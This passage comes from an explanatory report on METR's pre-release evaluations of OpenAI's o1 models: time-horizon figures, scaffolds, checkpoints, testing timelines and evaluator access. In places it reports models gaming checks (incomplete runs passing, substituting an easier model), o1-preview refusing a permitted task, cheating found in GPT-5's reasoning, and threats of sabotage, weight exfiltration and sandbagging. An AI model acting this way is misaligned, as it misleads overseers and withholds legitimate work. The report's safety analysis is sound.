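The data file labels o1's scaffold "flock", while Kwa and colleagues call it Triframe. Both give the same time horizon for o1, so they presumably describe the same runs.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* announced the revision in January 2026. METR had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and corrected or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The announcement doesn't list revised figures for o1, o1-preview or either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the last column relies on secondary tables compiled from METR's dashboard. The announcement gives 5 minutes for GPT-4o instead of 6. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, and differences of a minute or two mean very little.

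The o1 models' time horizons changed less than those of the two Claude models, which fell by 30% to 40%. This widened the o1 models' lead, but differences in ability may not be the only cause. METR attributes most of the changes in its revised estimates to the new tasks and to chance. It also ran o1-preview on its old testing system, because OpenAI withdrew the model before METR could run it on the new one.

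### Why two hours became forty minutes

In December 2024, an early version of o1 matched people who had two hours per task. A few months later, METR put o1's time horizon at 39 minutes. The two figures compare the model with people in different ways.

The human time equivalent is the time limit people would need to match the agent's average score. People who run out of time or answer incorrectly lower the human average, so reaching a given score takes a longer limit. The time horizon instead bases each task's length on the times of people who succeeded, which can be much shorter than the limit.

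Suppose four people have two hours for a task. One finishes in 30 minutes, another in 50, and the other two fail. Their average score is 0.5. The geometric mean of the two successful times is √(30 × 50), or about 39 minutes. An agent that succeeds half the time at tasks like this one does as well as people given two hours, but its 50% time horizon is about 39 minutes.

The same effect helps explain why METR's baseliners had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though they could spend up to eight hours on a task.

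Other models' figures also fell. METR had estimated a human time equivalent of about 30 minutes for both GPT-4o and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their original time horizons were 9 and 18 minutes, respectively. GPT-4o's figure fell by a factor of 3.3 and o1's by a factor of 3.1.

Partial credit probably explains some of the gap. The 2024 scores included it, but the time horizon counts a task as a success only if the agent reaches a pass mark that METR based on human performance. When Kwa and colleagues tried giving partial credit, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, rose from just under an hour to nearly two hours. They thought this overstated what recent models could do, because it is easier to get half marks on most tasks than to match people on half of them.

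The fitted curve explains almost none of the gap. Averaging o1's curve over the six time groups of the 2024 suite gives a score of about 0.45. On the idealised scale, where a person finishes every task in exactly its listed time, this corresponds to about 41 minutes, nearly the same as the horizon. The rest of the gap must come from how real people performed, from partial credit, or from differences in the tasks and the version of o1. Working out how much each contributes would require the early o1's exact score on the 2024 tasks.

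The drop therefore doesn't mean that METR had overrated o1 in December, but it complicates comparisons with METR's one-hour cut-off. o1 is above an hour on one measure and below it on the other, and METR had defined the cut-off with a third formula.

### What METR learned about scaffolds and budgets

In the 2025 measurements, METR spent more effort on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on any other model. According to Kwa and colleagues, each received about two to three weeks of an engineer's time, while the other models used the same scaffolds with at most minor changes.

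This partly answers the complaint that METR had helped o1 and not Claude. With similar effort put into both models, o1's time horizon was about twice as long as the original Claude's, and more than three times as long in the revised figures. o1's lead over the upgraded Claude is less certain, because that model was tested with a scaffold developed before its release.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether models were running out of tokens. All of them did better with larger budgets, but most stopped improving well before the limit, so letting o1 run longer in the same scaffold would probably have gained little. Using the computing power in another way, such as making many separate attempts and keeping the best, might have helped more. Extra attempts would have been affordable, since more than 80% of the successful runs across all models cost less than a tenth of the cost of an expert's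 time.

By 2026 METR had more evidence about how much its results depended on the setup. It was moving from Vivaria, its own testing system, to Inspect, a public one developed by UK AISI, and the scaffolds and prompts changed somewhat too. METR ran five models in both systems on the original tasks.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 |
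| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released after o1, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But when it compared GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the enlarged suite, their time horizons were almost identical in the two systems. These effects are far smaller than the one METR saw when it first adapted a scaffold to o1-preview. This fits METR's other finding from 2026 that changing the scaffold matters little once a model can operate it properly.

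### The shortage of long tasks

Critics say the time horizon relies on too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, and warns against using so few to judge individual models or predict the pace of AI progress. The suite had another 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Seven of these were the RE-Bench tasks, each of which METR counted as eight hours long.

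The revision increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR now calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, which is a serious problem for measuring the best models of 2026.

The shortage of long tasks has less effect on the figures for o1-preview and o1, because most of the tasks are shorter than an hour. It matters more for claims about how o1 could perform on longer tasks. The predicted 30% success rate on two-hour tasks depends on the few tasks around that length and on the assumption that the curve has the right shape.

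### How much ability had METR missed?

METR's later measurements put the models in roughly the same order as its 2024 tests. o1-preview scored slightly higher than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with overlapping confidence intervals, and o1 scored higher than the upgraded version. The early o1's human time equivalent was four times GPT-4o's in 2024, and o1's time horizon was 4.3 times GPT-4o's in 2025. If METR had found much more ability in o1 since December, this ratio should have grown more, because GPT-4o had received little extra help.

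o1's lead did not extend to every kind of task. On RE-Bench, the upgraded Claude matched the human experts' average in 11% of its attempts, compared with 7% for o1 and 2% for o1-preview. When METR tried o1 and the upgraded Claude on six real problems from its own software, both scored zero on the same four.

These results count against the idea that a slightly better scaffold would have made o1 much more capable. They are weaker evidence against METR's broader warning, because METR used much the same kind of scaffold in 2025 as in December 2024, and Kwa and colleagues don't report giving o1 any extra training.

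Many of o1's remaining failures looked fixable. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 of its failed attempts and found that in 16, o1 had given up too early or submitted an answer without checking it. METR's guidelines class some kinds of early submission as spurious. Only two of the 32 involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 12 of 31 failures by an older version of GPT-4. Yet o1's failures remained after weeks of work on the scaffold, so they may be harder to fix than they look. Kwa and colleagues also note that o1 was failing at harder tasks than GPT-4, which may have made it more likely to give up.

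In one case, a small change did help. METR asked o1 to find a fact in a document that the instructions called the "AR report". o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was actually called the "ARA report", and guessed. It succeeded 34% of the time. METR then gave the files meaningless names and removed the phrase from the instructions. People took more than twice as long to do the new version, but o1 searched more widely, which it had already been able to do, and succeeded 50% of the time. However, this was a single task, and METR had changed the task, not the scaffold.

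Results from OpenAI's next models suggest that training could produce improvements that scaffolds had not. o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes in METR's original measurements, 2.4 times o1's. Kwa and colleagues thought that the rapid progress since 2024 might come from training models to carry out long series of actions, which the o1 models had struggled to do. o3's increase over o1 is also within the range of 1.5 to 3.5 times implied by the earlier rough estimate based on o1's spurious failures.

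That agreement may be a coincidence. o3 was a new model, and OpenAI may have improved its reasoning as well as its use of tools. o3's results show how much ability OpenAI could add in four months, but only testing o1 after a little extra training with METR's tools could have shown how much of that ability o1 already had.

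## What access METR had and how the results were used

METR had only a short time with the o1 models, which limited how many of the fixable failures it could fix. Its findings had no visible effect on the safety ratings OpenAI gave the models.

### Six days with o1-preview

According to OpenAI's September system card, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, o1-mini on 28 August and a newer version of o1-preview on 3 September. METR tested the models until 9 September, and OpenAI released them on 12 September.

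| Model | METR received it | Days until testing ended | Days until release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early o1-preview | 26 August | 14 | 17 |
| o1-mini | 28 August | 12 | 15 |
| o1-preview | 3 September | 6 | 9 |

METR could do some of the work in advance, since most of what it learned about running the early o1-preview probably applied to the newer version. But six days is very little time to run a model on tasks that can take people several days, read the failed attempts, change the scaffold and run everything again. When METR measured o1 again in 2025, it spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time getting better results from that one model.

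OpenAI published less about METR's access to o1. In the December card, OpenAI wrote that its outside testers had various versions of the model between October and early December, but gave no dates for METR. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists both o1 evaluations as partnerships with the developer. It dates METR's own report on o1 to 31 January 2025, eight weeks after OpenAI's card.

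METR also lacked information about the model, including the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. Another outside tester, Apollo Research, checked whether o1 would secretly pursue goals its developers didn't share. Apollo couldn't see o1's chain of thought and had to prompt the model for short summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI didn't say whether METR could see more.

### Testing unfinished versions

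The early checkpoint of o1 that METR tested was neither the o1 that OpenAI released nor o1 pro, a more expensive version that uses more computing power on each answer.

OpenAI ran most of its risk tests for o1-preview on a near-final version, then repeated some of them on the final one. Its own figures show how much the version tested can matter.

| Test | Near-final o1-preview | Final o1-preview |
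|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 28.4% | 41.4% |
| High-school hacking puzzles | 26.7% | 43.0% |
| College hacking puzzles | 0% | 0% |
| Professional hacking puzzles | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 73.1% | 81% |

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the software test, so anyone with access to only the near-final o1-preview would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

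On the hacking puzzles, the final version did about as well as a version without the extra safety training. The near-final model may therefore have had much the same skills, but its safety training may have kept it from using them. If so, testing a checkpoint can understate a model's ability even when training is nearly finished.

These numbers can't be used to correct METR's scores. OpenAI didn't say whether METR's 3 September version was the near-final one, the final one or something in between. For o1, the gap between METR's checkpoint and the release could have been larger or smaller.

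Changes in the testing method mattered about as much as which checkpoint was tested. By December, OpenAI had updated how it ran the hacking puzzles, and it described the new results as differing "slightly" from the old ones. The final o1-preview solved 25% of the college-level puzzles, up from none, and 16% of the professional ones, up from 7.3%.

### How OpenAI rated the models' autonomy

In 2024 OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks, to decide whether to release a model. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if the risk was rated high or lower. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group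 reviewed the test results and chose the ratings.

The group gave o1-preview, o1-mini and later o1 the same ratings: medium for persuasion and weapons, and low for autonomy and cybersecurity.

OpenAI used three kinds of autonomy test in September. One drew on its own interview questions for research engineers. A version of o1-preview without the extra safety training got about 80% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 60% for GPT-4o. OpenAI cautioned against reading much into this, because such questions test work that takes about an hour, whereas real research projects take months or years. Another test was SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wrote that the final model's higher score on it didn't change the rating.

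The remaining tests were closer to METR's worry about replication. The models had to rent a machine with a graphics chip, set up the language model Mistral 7B so that other programs could use it, and build a web server that gives access to a language model and checks requests using the Bitcoin network. They did well on simpler parts of these tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet, but completed none of the three. As with GPT-4o, a few incomplete attempts passed the automatic check. In some, the model had replaced Mistral 7B with one that was easier to set up.

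o1-preview also frequently refused to build a copy of OpenAI's programming interface. METR's guidelines would count this as a spurious failure. OpenAI partly allowed for it by charting the better result from the versions with and without safety training.

In December OpenAI added MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. With ten attempts at each, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions and o1 in 24%. On SWE-bench Verified, both models scored about 41%.

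Both times, OpenAI concluded that the models weren't good enough at copying themselves out of the company, improving themselves or acquiring resources for a medium autonomy rating. OpenAI didn't say in either card's autonomy section what score would have been enough.

### Did METR's results affect the rating?

There is no public evidence that METR's results affected the Safety Advisory Group's ratings. OpenAI wrote that the group chose them after reviewing OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reported METR's results in a separate section, and in September described the outside assessments as complementing its own. The group may have read METR's findings and seen no reason to change its mind, which would be understandable for o1-preview, since METR had found it no better than a model already on the market.

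A higher autonomy rating might not have changed the decision. All three models already rated medium in two other areas, and the framework allowed OpenAI to release a medium-risk model. METR's results could have blocked the release only by raising the autonomy rating two levels, to high. In January 2025 OpenAI rated its next reasoning model, o3-mini, medium for autonomy and released it.

OpenAI's admission that its tests gave only a lower bound sits awkwardly with a low rating, which needs an upper bound to support it.

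### Criticism of the card and the testing time

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made the most detailed complaint in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He was puzzled that o1 so often did worse than o1-preview in OpenAI's tests, and had drafted a post about it. He rewrote the post after learning that OpenAI hadn't run those tests on the model it released.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had written online that the company tested an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Mowshowitz replied that checking an older, weaker model defeats the purpose of a system card. He sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released model, but got no substantive answer in the two days before he published.

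The card describes the o1 in OpenAI's risk tests as "near-final", in a single sentence. OpenAI had disclosed more in September, when it gave the final o1-preview's scores on several tests where they differed from the earlier version's. In December it gave no such scores for o1 on the hacking or software tests, so readers couldn't tell how much the changes between the near-final and final models affected those results.

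Mowshowitz was more worried about later models than about o1. He thought o1 might deserve a medium rating in more areas, but would have been surprised if it deserved a high one. But if OpenAI kept testing old checkpoints without getting their best performance, it could one day rate a high-risk model as medium and release it. He considered METR's results the most important part of the system card because they suggested that fairly simple fixes could make o1 a much better agent.

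Mowshowitz assumed that METR had tested the finished o1, but according to the card, it tested an early checkpoint. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because if the early checkpoint already matched people with two hours per task, the released model might have done better.

Forum readers who discussed the September evaluation were more concerned about how long METR had to do it. One asked why METR should need more than ten days if it only had to run a new model through its existing testing program. Others answered that METR had run out of time to fix the spurious failures. They feared that if testers need weeks to learn how to run each new kind of model, a warning could come too late. One wanted the law to set a minimum testing period and the results to go to officials who could stop a release.

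METR's experience favours those who wanted more time. It did plug o1-preview into its standard scaffold, and the score it got was misleadingly low.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. In September 2024, METR had about ten working days, counting from its first access to the early o1-preview, and five with the newer version.

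### What can be said for OpenAI's approach

OpenAI let outsiders test the models before release and published their findings, including some that reflected poorly on the tests. OpenAI's system cards include METR's reasons for thinking its scores were too low. OpenAI also gave a version of o1 to the US and UK AI Safety Institutes.

Roon defended testing an older checkpoint by pointing out that OpenAI's risk tests are meant to establish that a model isn't dangerous, not to show its best scores. This is reasonable if no plausible improvement could make the tested version dangerous. The o1 models failed all the main replication tasks, which suggests that they were far from a high rating. But the argument gets weaker as models approach the threshold, and to use it OpenAI would need to know roughly how much a model can improve between the last test and the release.

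Besides testing, OpenAI relied on monitoring and controls after release. It argued in the December card that releasing models gradually and watching how people use them would reveal abilities that testers had missed. It used automatic filters to block unsafe requests, and it could suspend users who misused the models. Because o1 ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could also restrict it or take it offline if something went wrong, which would not have been possible if it had published the weights.

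Gradual release works best against harms that start small and show up in customers' conversations. It helps much less if someone steals the weights or if a model causes trouble inside the company before any customer has used it.

### Why METR thinks testing before release is not enough

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a model just before release is not an adequate way to manage the risks. It included its own earlier work among the efforts that had focused on this kind of testing.

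Testing before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medicines, because the main danger is to the people who use them. METR thinks powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen or nuclear technology, which can harm the public while it is still in the laboratory. It gave three ways this could happen:

- Someone could steal the model's weights. The company can end misuse by its customers by taking the model offline, but it remains exposed to theft for as long as it has the weights.
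- Employees could misuse the model. If the company tests it only after staff have started using it, the test comes too late to prevent this.
- The model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. It might do this while the company is still training it.

METR wanted companies to predict a model's abilities before training it, and to test it for dangerous abilities before many of their own staff use it. It also called for better protection of model weights, monitoring of models inside the company, more openness about safety decisions and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

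This is partly a criticism of METR's schedule in 2024. OpenAI had already trained the early o1-preview by the time METR received it, so the model was already at risk of theft. The criticism is less fair to OpenAI's framework, which limited further development as well as release. OpenAI also wrote that it had run its own tests throughout training.

METR called testing before release "likely a necessary measure", since it can prevent harms such as cybercrime by customers. It said it was emphasising the other measures because they got much less attention.

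### How evaluators' access has changed

METR had no more time for its next OpenAI evaluation than it had in September. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. According to a copy of METR's post on Longterm Wiki, METR didn't think its tests, or the results OpenAI shared, were enough to rule out all large-scale risks. It based its tentative view of the model mainly on its general understanding of what current models could do.

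METR then got more time with several models. Most of the figures below come from miclchen, who compiled them with the help of an AI model and checked some by hand.

| Model | Release | Time METR had or spent testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days, after 8 with an earlier version |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About a week for most of the work |
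| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks |

Other evaluators still had very little time with models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, UK AISI had three working days with it. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment, because designing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

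METR's access improved more clearly in quality than in length. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether METR's results could be misleading. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes an assurance that OpenAI had shared any technique or tool it knew would drastically improve performance. If OpenAI had given a similar assurance in 2024, METR might have received the tool formats it lacked for o1, although it would still have had to take OpenAI's word that nothing was missing.

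METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) sets out a plan to regularly assess each company as a whole, not only its individual releases. For the first of these assessments, in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026*.

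METR's most extensive access so far was at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access".

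METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Tests on a finished model could not have shown this, because the pace depends on how the company works between releases.

METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic could also remove unpublished information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether the conclusions depended on it. Outsiders therefore have to take more on trust than they did with METR's 2024 tests, which used tasks and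 methods METR had described publicly.

But METR was free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. OpenAI's 2024 system cards include no comparable judgement from METR on whether o1-preview and o1 deserved their low autonomy ratings.
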